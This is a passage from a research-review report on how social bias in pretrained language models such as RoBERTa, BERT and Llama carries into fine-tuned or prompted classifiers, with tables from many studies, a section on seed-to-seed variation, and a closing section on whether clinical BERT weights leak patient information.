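Neither worked on pretrained RoBERTa. After rebalancing, the pattern of downstream bias had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. After scrubbing, the correlation was 0.99 when they removed the toxic mentions and 0.93 when they removed every mention. But the result of scrubbing was very different for a model that had never had any pretraining:

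| Match with the original pattern of bias | Identity terms left in the fine-tuning data | All mentions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the original) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The original pattern disappeared only when Steed and colleagues removed both sources of bias. Debiasing and scrubbing each failed alone because the pretraining text and the fine-tuning text each contain enough prejudice to produce the bias. A handful of mentions of "gay" in the fine-tuning data was enough to give a model without pretraining the same bias as the pretrained one.

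In Steed and colleagues' smallest example, pretrained RoBERTa still labelled a text containing only the word "gay" as toxic after they removed the mentions from the fine-tuning data, so it could not have learned this from that data. They suspect it came from the pretraining text, where people often use the word as an insult. This example supports the view of Hugging Face's staff, although the main experiments contradicted it.

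Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, give a piece of mathematics that helps explain why deleting a word can protect a prejudice about it. Imagine a very simple classifier that has one weight per word, adds up the weights of the words in a comment and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma$. Each training example $x_i$, with label $y_i$, changes the weights $w$ in proportion to

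$$\nabla \ell_{w}(x_i, y_i) = (\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i)\, x_i$$

This is the example multiplied by a number. If a word doesn't appear in the example, its entry in $x_i$ is zero and its weight doesn't change. Suppose pretraining left "gay" with a weight of 2. After training on a million comments that never mention the word, the weight is still 2, and a comment consisting only of that word gets a toxicity score of $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. In RoBERTa, words share most of the weights, so training on other comments will somewhat change how it processes "gay", but examples without the word don't correct the bias directly.

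Rebalancing the biographies did little to reduce bias, for a different reason. Equal numbers of male and female nurses don't change how people write about each, and the classifier can use any difference in wording. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) tried removing such wording in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*. They work in model risk management at Wells Fargo, and they first repeated the main experiments with BERT, with largely the same results on pretraining, noise and rebalancing. Their paper follows the original closely and repeats its misprinted formula. They then deleted the 75 words in the biographies that BERT represents most like "he" and "she", and downstream bias fell for every occupation. The method needs care, since such a list could include words that a classifier legitimately needs, such as "midwife". For the comments, they removed the identity terms instead, which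 seemed to reduce bias only in a model without pretraining.

### Cases where upstream bias does reach the classifier

Salman and colleagues worked with images, where it is easy to ensure that the fine-tuning data contain no trace of a bias. In one experiment they stamped a yellow square on some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and pretrained a model on the altered collection. Then they fine-tuned it on other collections with no yellow squares. Adding a square to a test image still caused the finished classifier to make mistakes. The effect was weaker when they retrained the whole network than when they retrained only the last layer, but it was still present.

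They found the same with more natural biases. They pretrained a model on photographs in which dogs, but never cats, appeared with people. After fine-tuning on pictures without people, the classifier was still more likely to predict "dog" when a person was in the frame. Another model was pretrained on faces in which the men were mostly old and the women mostly young. After fine-tuning on women alone, half of them old and half young, it still tended to classify men as old. Even an unaltered ImageNet model, which associated yellow circles with tennis balls, passed this bias on to a classifier that had no tennis ball category. Classifiers trained from scratch on the same data did not react to the circles.

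One of these experiments suggests a remedy. When Salman and colleagues scattered the yellow square at random across all categories of the fine-tuning data, retraining the whole model removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not. The equivalent for a comment filter would be to add harmless comments that mention gay patients, so that training can correct the bias. But a social group is much harder to isolate than a square. In the face experiment, adding equal numbers of old and young men did not remove the bias, at least when only the last layer could change.

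If bias can survive fine-tuning, perhaps fairness can too. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this idea on RoBERTa in two stages. They first fine-tuned it to detect hate speech while penalising any reliance on group names:

$$\ell + \alpha \sum_{w} \phi(w, x)^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\phi(w,x)$ is the change in the prediction when a group name $w$, such as "muslim", is removed from the text $x$. They then removed the classification head and fine-tuned the rest of the model on a second dataset without the penalty. The two main datasets came from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The table gives their most reliable measure, the sum of the gaps between each group name's false positive rate and the overall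 rate on 77,000 test sentences. Lower values are better.

| | One half of Gab, then the other | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second dataset only | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both datasets, no penalty | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both datasets, penalty on the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Second dataset only, with penalty | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the benefit transfers, and it clearly does when both stages use the same kind of data. When the data change, most of the improvement comes from the extra round of training itself. The penalty accounts for a further drop of only 1.8 or 1.4, which is within the variation between runs. Other combinations failed. Pretraining on occupations and then fine-tuning on a pronoun task left more bias than skipping the first stage. One of two versions of a model debiased for group names and dialect together,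 using Stormfront and a set of tweets, did no better on Gab by this measure than plain RoBERTa. Applying the penalty in the final stage worked better than everything else in the table.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, came closest to asking what would have happened if RoBERTa's developers had chosen different text. They continued its pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning news or Reddit posts, after filtering out likely hate speech, and then fine-tuned each version on identical data. Overall scores for detecting hate speech hardly changed. The scores for hate speech against particular groups changed more:

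| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Both left-leaning versions did better on hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues report that right-leaning versions tend to do better when the targets are white people or men, but the scores for men don't really support this, because the right-leaning Reddit version scored lowest. For misinformation, they report that each side's models were stricter with the other side's media. The right-leaning Reddit version also scored almost three points lower overall on that task than plain RoBERTa (86.0 against 88.8).

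Most of the differences between groups are only one or two points, and the breakdown has no error margins, so some of them could be chance. But the consistent gap for Black and LGBTQ+ targets is hard to attribute to chance. It came from text that the researchers had already screened for hate, so a filter for toxic pages would not have prevented it.

The strongest recent evidence for transfer comes from generative models. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three open-weight models, from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families, to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who has difficulty repaying a loan. They then fine-tuned each model to predict income, employment or credit risk from a short description of a person. The gaps between men and women were smaller than without the debiasing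 step in 23 of 27 comparisons.

Debiasing Llama cut the upstream gap by about 90%, from 0.56 to 0.06. The downstream gap in error rates fell by only 7% for income (from 0.300 to 0.280) and 4% for employment (from 0.275 to 0.265), and it rose for credit risk (from 0.130 to 0.240). Upstream bias therefore seems to cause some of the downstream gap in these models, but only a small part of it.

### Upstream scores as a warning sign

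An organisation might also hope to use upstream bias scores to choose the least biased of several pretrained models. This works only if the scores predict downstream bias, whether or not upstream bias causes it.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this for word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represented words before models such as BERT. The usual measure of bias in embeddings, WEAT, checks whether male words sit closer to career words than female words do. They made embeddings more or less biased and trained hundreds of systems on them, either to detect hate speech in English or Spanish or to work out whom a pronoun referred to in English. They then compared the WEAT scores with the systems' errors.

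The study found no relationship between WEAT scores and bias in the finished system that held across tasks, languages and types of embedding. One type of embedding showed a moderate positive correlation on the pronoun task. Most other combinations showed none, and a few showed a negative one, meaning that a better WEAT score went with a more biased system. The embeddings were frozen, so training the systems could not change them. This makes the result quite strong evidence against WEAT, because bias in the embeddings should have carried over easily.

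Part of the problem is that the two measures often test different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the downstream tests, and the correlation becomes moderate to high for the pronoun task but stays near zero for hate speech. Even on the pronoun task, a performance gap of about 0.1 remained at the ideal WEAT score of zero. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that an upstream score that had correlated strongly with downstream bias no longer did so ($r^2 = 0.025$) when the researchers computed it on a different dataset from the one used downstream.

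More recent work hasn't shown these scores to be any better at predicting downstream bias. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) states its conclusion in its title, and its literature review notes that an upstream score can change while downstream behaviour stays the same. The ten completions on RoBERTa's model card are a much cruder measure than any of these scores. They are good evidence of representational harm, but a team can't use them to predict which patients' comments its filter will misclassify.

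### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ most in how much a model could learn about the groups from the fine-tuning data. Steed and colleagues' biographies contain a lot of gendered wording, and the labels reflect the fact that most surgeons are men. A model without pretraining can learn the bias from them in a few passes, so pretraining can add little. Salman and colleagues removed the relevant feature from their fine-tuning data, so any bias they found could only have come from the pretrained model. The two designs are most alike in the case of the scrubbed comments, where the results agree.

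How far training can move the weights also matters. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines models that match images with text, without fine-tuning them, and finds that upstream bias carries through to search results. *From Global to Local* (2025) looks at CLIP, a well-known model of the same type, after further training. It finds pretraining bias "largely irrelevant to downstream bias", because different versions end up with much the same internal representations once developers adapt them to the same language model. Arzaghi and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen, and this may be one reason their upstream changes survived. But freezing alone doesn't reliably predict whether such changes will survive. When Jin and colleagues froze their debiased RoBERTa, bias fell in one of three tests and rose in the other two. *Bias after Prompting*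 (2025) reports transfer in generative models that people prompt without training, which leaves the original weights unchanged.

The kind of bias may also matter. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studies cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. When the same pretrained models were instruction-tuned on different data, the resulting biases depended mainly on the pretrained model. This doesn't contradict Steed and colleagues, because instruction tuning covers many subjects lightly, whereas fine-tuning on 400,000 biographies trains a model intensively on a single task. But it suggests that their result won't hold for every kind of bias or fine-tuning.

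The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Steed and colleagues mainly asked whether the overall pattern of bias changed, while Feng and colleagues asked whether any group's score changed. Both findings can be true of the same classifier, because a two-point shift for one group could matter to the people in it but barely change a correlation of 0.93.

The hospital's dataset is so small that none of these experiments closely matches its situation. Steed and colleagues had 130,000 comments, enough for the fine-tuning data to outweigh the pretrained associations. Perhaps a dozen of the hospital's 8,000 forum comments mention a particular religion or disability, and some groups won't appear at all. Salman and colleagues' mathematics suggests that the pretrained associations will matter most for these rare or missing groups. Results were erratic on the one small dataset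 in Arzaghi and colleagues' study, which covered credit risk. Debiasing roughly halved the gap in error rates for Phi and nearly doubled it for Llama. A test set drawn from the same forum would have the same gaps in coverage, so the team would need to write or collect extra harmless comments about the missing groups to see how its filter treats them.

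## Does inherited bias persist in newer open models that follow instructions?

If the forum team decides that 8,000 labelled comments are too few for fine-tuning, it could download an open-weight generative model that already follows instructions and ask it whether each comment is abusive. This would leave the model's weights unchanged. In Steed and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa learned from hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and its errors on biographies mostly followed the patterns in those examples. A prompted model has no task dataset that could overwrite its earlier associations, only the instructions and perhaps a few examples in the prompt.

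Developers train these models further before release. This post-training includes instruction tuning and usually some training on people's preferences between answers. The question for a prompted model is therefore how much bias from pretraining remains after post-training, and whether a well-written prompt can deal with it.

### Bias before and after prompting

*Bias after Prompting* covers the instruction-tuned versions of four models: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. The main test is WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In half of them, grammar settles whom the pronoun refers to. In the other half it could be either person, and "Unknown" is the right answer. Each occupation $o$ gets a selection bias score:

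$$\text{SB}_o = P(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{male pronoun}) - P(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{female pronoun})$$

If a model picks the carpenter in 80% of sentences with "he" and 40% of sentences with "she", the score is 40 points. The overall figure is the average score across 40 occupations, ignoring whether each score is positive or negative.

The researchers measured this once while the model simply continued a text and again when they asked it a multiple-choice question. The two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. That is less surprising than it would be after fine-tuning, because both measurements use the same weights. The size of the bias, which a correlation ignores, sometimes changed a lot:

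| Average selection bias, in points | Continuing a text | Answering a question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, grammar settles the answer | 27.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, ambiguous | 46.0 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, grammar settles the answer | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, ambiguous | 38.4 | 17.1 |

Asking a clear question helped the smaller model only when the sentence contained the answer. Even then, the model was right 98.4% of the time when the answer fitted the stereotype and 91.5% of the time when it didn't. These unequal error rates come from resolving pronouns, which is a very different task from moderating comments.

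The study also reports correlations for age, religion and other characteristics, using questions from the BBQ benchmark. The correlation for age is at least 0.98, but it compares only two groups (old and not old) over five runs. Any consistent difference between two groups produces a near-perfect correlation, so this result shows little more than that the model was biased in the same direction both times.

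Instruction tuning reduced average selection bias modestly, from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon. The pattern across occupations hardly changed in either model.

### Prompts that ask for fairness

An earlier version of the same research, by Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, tried prompts that ask for fair answers and prompts that ask for prejudiced ones. *Bias after Prompting* adds more elaborate methods. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

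| Prompt | Average selection bias | Correlation with bias before prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Asks for an answer that promotes gender equality | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| Asks for an answer that embraces misogyny | 32.8 | 0.97 |
| Has the model explain possible stereotypes first | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| Asks with neutral placeholders, then with the original words | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| States the opposite stereotypes about most people in each job | 9.3 | −0.47 |

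Appealing to equality barely reduced the bias, and asking the model to think about stereotypes slightly increased it. The placeholder method worked much better, but it lowered accuracy by nearly five points on sentences where grammar determines the answer. Stating opposite stereotypes also reduced the bias, but a forum team has no ready list of stereotypes to reverse for every group of patients.

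The paper concludes that no prompt reliably stops bias from transferring, because the correlation stayed high in other models. With placeholders, it was 0.88 for Llama 3 70B, 0.95 for Mistral and 0.93 for Falcon. But placeholders substantially reduced the size of the bias in those models too. The paper's conclusion is therefore somewhat too pessimistic, since a smaller bias with the same pattern is still an improvement for people affected by the errors.

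These models date from 2023 and 2024. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested five somewhat newer ones, including on text with the kinds of mistakes people make when writing English as a second language. In the table, the pronoun gap is accuracy on stereotypical WinoBias sentences minus accuracy on the others. The last column scores the model's choices when it had to give a benefit or opportunity to either a man or a woman, where 100 means it always chose the woman and 0 means an even split.

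| Model | Pronoun gap, correct English | Pronoun gap, errors in about 20% of words | Lean towards women in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 31.8 | 22.9 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 16.0 | 20.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.0 | 23.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.5 | 14.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 10.4 | 10.2 |

All five models still showed gender stereotypes, though the largest Qwen model's gap was less than a quarter of Llama 3.1's. Llama 3.1's gap is about four times the 7 points that the Apple team's results imply for its predecessor, probably because the two studies used different prompts and sentences. Absolute scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

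The last column shows the opposite pattern. Mistral chose the woman in about 69% of decisions, yet it did worse on sentences that broke gender stereotypes. A team that tested only hiring-style decisions would conclude that the model favoured women and miss the stereotypes. The learner errors matter for a hospital because many patients write in a second language, and learners typically get 10–20% of words wrong. Fine-tuning on text with such errors reduced the extra bias those errors caused.

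### When the associations form

To find out where such biases come from, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. Most came from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families, whose developers publish these copies. They used two collections of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs in a revised version) and StereoSet (2,106). One pair from CrowS-Pairs is "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, adjusted for length. If a sentence $x$ takes up $b(x)$ bytes (roughly, characters), then:

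$$s(x) = \frac{\log P(x)}{b(x)} \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\text{pairs where } s(\text{stereotyped}) > s(\text{other})}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Only the direction of each preference matters, so a narrow one counts as much as an overwhelming one. The table shows CrowS-Pairs scores for the OLMo 2 model with a billion weights:

| Stage of training | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
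| Untrained | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 20.7% |
| 10,000 steps (0.5% of pretraining) | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 34.2% |
| 130,000 steps (6.8%) | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 43.2% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.4% | 43.2% |
| After post-training | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 44.1% |

Yahia and colleagues say that the model acquired its bias in the first 6.82% of pretraining. Nearly two thirds of the total rise in the bias score happened in the first 0.5% of pretraining. The overall score barely changed after the early rise, and post-training did not change it, although the score for race fell by about three points.

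The model with random weights (top row) can't have learned any stereotypes, yet it scores 57% on gender and 21% on religion, so the 50% that Yahia and colleagues treat as neutral is not a reliable neutral point. Such a model gives every token roughly the same probability, so its score probably reflects which sentence splits into fewer tokens for its length. The change during training is therefore more informative than the distance from 50%. The finished model's 44% on religion would suggest a mild preference against stereotypes if 50% were neutral, but it is 23 points higher than the model's score before training.

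To see whether the bias came from the training text, they counted how often words appear near each other, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

If two words appear within 40 words of each other eight times as often as chance would predict, their PMI is 3. For each sentence pair, the researchers subtracted the PMI of the group and the opposite trait from the PMI of the group and the stereotyped trait. They then compared this difference with the model's preferences, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no relationship. From step 2,000 onwards, pairs with a stronger stereotype in the text tended to show a stronger one in the model, in both families and on both benchmarks. This is decent evidence that the models learn stereotypes from ordinary word patterns while they learn the language.

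The random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training text, made little difference to the overall CrowS-Pairs score. Ten Pythia models that differed only in their seed scored within 3.94 points of each other. Their scores for physical appearance differed by up to 19.44 points, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the difference amounts to 14 pairs. Ten rounds of 72 coin tosses would vary about as much, so a category this small is a poor basis for an organisation to choose between models.

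### Whether debiasing has to happen during pretraining

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining. They base this on an experiment with models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They added noise to the word for the social group, which disrupted the model's preference, then restored internal values one position at a time to see which ones brought the preference back. Values copied from the instruction-tuned version worked about as well in the base model as the base model's own, and vice versa. Post-training apparently left the internal basis of the bias almost unchanged.

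But they didn't try to debias a model during pretraining. The closest they came was comparing 25 models trained on different mixtures of text. The models scored between 52.0% and 59.75% on CrowS-Pairs, and the effects of changing the mixture were hard to predict. Keeping only the top-ranked 10% of documents raised the score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Removing Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. The results show that ordinary post-training doesn't remove these preferences, but they don't rule out that other methods applied after pretraining could.

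Arzaghi and colleagues have evidence that something can. The table compares their debiasing method, in the last row, with two others they tried on the same finished models. Each figure is the gap between the probabilities of "women" and "men" as answers:

| Gap after treatment (0 is even) | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Phi 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
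| Unlearning the stereotyped answer | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| The same, with a penalty on the gap | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

DPO, a common post-training method, did little here, which fits Yahia and colleagues' findings. Plain unlearning overcorrected two models, which then almost always chose the opposite answer. Adding a penalty of $(p_{\text{stereo}} - p_{\text{anti}})^2$ fixed this, with almost no loss in general language ability. The treatment also reduced gender bias on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, which weren't part of the training. So a developer, or a later user with enough computing power, can greatly reduce this kind of preference after pretraining by targeting it directly.

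Tests that use sentence pairs or answer probabilities don't measure whether a model makes more errors for some groups than for others in a task. A model that scores 60% on CrowS-Pairs might flag harmless comments from every group at the same rate, while one that scores 50% might flag some groups' harmless comments more often. Yahia and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with Steed and colleagues' finding that RoBERTa's errors on biographies mostly followed the fine-tuning data.

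Arzaghi and colleagues' results also suggest why the two might be compatible. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the same employment, income and credit records without any language model. Its gaps in error rates between men and women were 0.61, 0.37 and 0.16, all larger than those of the fine-tuned Llama (0.28, 0.30 and 0.13). Pretraining text can't have caused these gaps, because the model wasn't trained on any. In another test, they froze Llama and trained only a logistic regression on its output. Debiasing Llama beforehand cut the gaps by just 4%, 7% and 11%, even though its weights hadn't changed since. It seems that the labelled examples used to train a classifier largely determine its errors, whether or not that training also changes the language model.

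If that is right, debiasing should matter more when people prompt a model without training it. To test this, someone would need to give a model and its debiased copy the same classification task, once with prompting and once with fine-tuning, and compare the error rates for each group. Arzaghi and colleagues made the fine-tuning comparison for three models. Until someone makes the prompting comparison on a task such as comment moderation, a team that relies on prompting can't assume Steed and colleagues' fairly reassuring result applies to its model.

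### Prejudice about dialect

Tests that name a social group can miss bias that appears only when the group isn't named. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models, including RoBERTa, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models were given short texts in either African American English or standard American English and asked about the writer. Some of the texts were translations of each other, so they differed only in dialect.

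When asked directly about African Americans, RoBERTa and the two GPT models produced more positive descriptions than people had given in any of the surveys Hofmann and colleagues used for comparison, which date back to 1933. When prompted only with text in African American English, they produced more negative associations than any of those surveys had recorded. RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 linked the dialect most strongly with words such as "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The models also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical murder trials, chose the death penalty for them more often.

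Hofmann and colleagues found the widest gap between open and hidden stereotypes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained with human feedback. They argue that this training hides racism without removing it. RoBERTa showed a gap without such training, so human feedback can't be the only cause. Training with feedback could still add to the problem through the reward model, which stands in for human raters. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English. It also reports that the dialect makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets.

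*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models still linked negative traits to tweets in the dialect, and did so more strongly when they were given both versions of a tweet together. That is a concern for any system that ranks messages or essays against each other. Naming the dialect made the bias worse, so the polite responses that Hofmann and colleagues saw when they named a race may not extend to dialects. Fine-tuning for fairness reduced bias on some traits when the model was given one tweet at a time, but the gains didn't hold consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

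*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measures a milder effect, whether a model continues a text in the writer's dialect. All six models tested leaned towards standard English instead. A tool that drafts replies or summarises a patient's words could therefore change how the patient sounds, though the result doesn't show that the models produce harsh judgements of the writer. The most effective remedy, ahead of prompting and LoRA fine-tuning, was to adjust the model's internal values as it ran. This requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital would have with an open-weight model but not with an ordinary commercial service.

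## What can fine-tuning change besides the task it is meant to teach?

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that the new examples don't cover, and the risks depend on what the model could do beforehand. RoBERTa was never trained to refuse requests, so it has no refusals to weaken. If the hospital team fine-tunes it, the main risks are that the classifier relies on accidental shortcuts and that its weights reveal something about the training records. The privacy risk is greater with an open-weight chat model. Its developer has also trained it to refuse harmful requests, and further training can weaken those refusals even if every new example is harmless.

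### Equal test scores, different classifiers

If the team fine-tunes RoBERTa twice on the same 8,000 comments, changing only the random seed, the two finished classifiers will differ because the seed determines the head's initial weights and the order of the examples. Teams tend to treat the seed as a technicality because the test scores are usually almost the same.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Only the head's initial weights and the order of the training examples differed between runs. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 classifiers scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

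They then tried the classifiers on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a classifier that uses the shortcut will answer that it does. The table gives accuracy on the pairs where this shortcut fails:

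| Type of pair | Worst run | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw ...") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause ("... the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would score 50%, so even the best runs were mediocre and most were much worse than chance. The runs were fairly consistent on the other five of HANS's six broad categories, though consistently bad on two of them.

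On the ordinary test sentences, any two runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time. If that rate held on the forum, two classifiers the team regarded as interchangeable would disagree on about 7 of every 100 comments. The forum's disagreement rate would probably be lower, because its comments get one of two labels and this task had three.

Training many classifiers and keeping the one with the best test score doesn't solve the problem. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for the smaller and larger versions of BERT. For the smaller version, the runs that scored in the top 15% on one test set did only 0.09 percentage points better than average on another. Most of the apparent differences between runs came from which examples were in the test set. For the larger version, the differences were mostly real, with a standard deviation of about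 2 points, so choosing by score makes more sense. RoBERTa's standard version is close in size to the smaller BERT.

### Why training doesn't settle the matter

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain results like these with a general idea. Training looks for a classifier $f$ with a low expected error on examples from some source $P$:

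$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a single example with text $X$ and label $Y$. The test examples normally also come from $P$. If many classifiers reach about the same $R_P$, the procedure is underspecified, and neither training nor the test score can distinguish between them, even if they behave very differently on other text.

The simple classifier with one weight per word, which appeared earlier in connection with Salman and colleagues' work, makes this concrete. Suppose that in the hospital's labelled comments the words "schizophrenic" and "psycho" always appear together, in abusive comments. Each example then changes the two weights by exactly the same amount, so the difference between them never moves from its random starting value:

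$$w_1^{\text{end}} - w_2^{\text{end}} = w_1^{\text{start}} - w_2^{\text{start}}$$

If training raises the sum of the two weights from 0 to 4, a run that starts at (2, −2) ends at (4, 0), and a run that starts at (−2, 2) ends at (0, 4). Both classifiers score a comment containing both words at $\sigma(4)$, or 98%, and they get identical test results. But suppose a patient mentions being schizophrenic and uses no insult. If we ignore the comment's other words, one classifier scores it at 98% and the other at 50%. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, but a few harmless comments containing "schizophrenic" without the insult would.

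Something similar seems to happen in BERT, which is far more complicated. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that McCoy and colleagues' 100 classifiers fall into two separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. The classifiers in one region use grammar to some extent, and those in the other rely on shared words.

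D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in gender stereotypes. They pretrained BERT's larger version five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then measured how much closer each model placed an occupation to "woman" than to "man":

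$$\Delta = \text{sim}(\text{a woman is walking},\ \text{a doctor is walking}) - \text{sim}(\text{a man is walking},\ \text{a doctor is walking})$$

Across models, the correlation between $\Delta$ for an occupation and the share of its US workers who are women ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. On a pronoun task, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, even though accuracy varied only between 96.0% and 96.5%. Test accuracy was only weakly correlated with how strongly a model relied on stereotypes (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08).

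A model can be accurate without relying heavily on gender, so a team could train several classifiers and keep one that does well on a stereotype test, probably with little loss of accuracy. But D'Amour and colleagues also ran a dozen tests of other shortcuts, and doing well on one was usually a poor predictor of doing well on the others, so the team would need a test of the behaviour it cares about.

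The pretraining seed also mattered, and a hospital that downloads RoBERTa can't change it. The five copies of BERT differed by 3.35 points on StereoSet's combined score for language ability and stereotyping, more than the gap between the top six models on the benchmark's public leaderboard in October 2020. Differences between copies also persisted after fine-tuning. This is slightly at odds with Steed and colleagues' results, although $\Delta$ measures associations and they measured unequal errors.

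### What an encoder's weights reveal about its training records

A hospital that has trained a good model on patient records may want to share it with other hospitals or publish it. The weights don't contain the records as such, but the records shaped them, so someone might be able to recover patient information from the weights.

In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) tried to recover patients' conditions from a version of BERT trained on their hospital notes. They used 1.2 million notes from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records whose curators had removed the patients' names. They put invented names in their place, then continued BERT's fill-in-the-blank training on the notes.

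Lehman and colleagues' simplest attack had the model complete sentences such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with ...". It scored an AUC of 0.61, where AUC is the probability that a condition the patient has ranks above one the patient doesn't have (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ranking conditions by how common they are, without using the model, scored 0.93. Inserting the patient's name into every sentence of the training notes raised the attack's score only to 0.62. The researchers also trained a classifier to read conditions from the model's internal numbers. It did slightly better without the patient's name than with it, so it had apparently learned which conditions are common rather than who had them.

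Lehman and colleagues were careful not to declare such models safe. Only 0.3% of the sentences in the notes mention a patient's surname, and other hospitals may use names more often. When the model generated a sentence containing both a patient's name and a condition, the patient had that condition 23.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% for an ordinary BERT that had never seen the notes. They couldn't tell whether the model had memorised this information or had just learned which conditions are common in that hospital. They advised researchers to release only models trained on fully de-identified text.

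Other early results were also fairly reassuring. In *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021) tested whether an attacker who has a clinical note can tell if it was in the training data. They measured leakage of at most 7%, and less for models like BERT than for generative ones.

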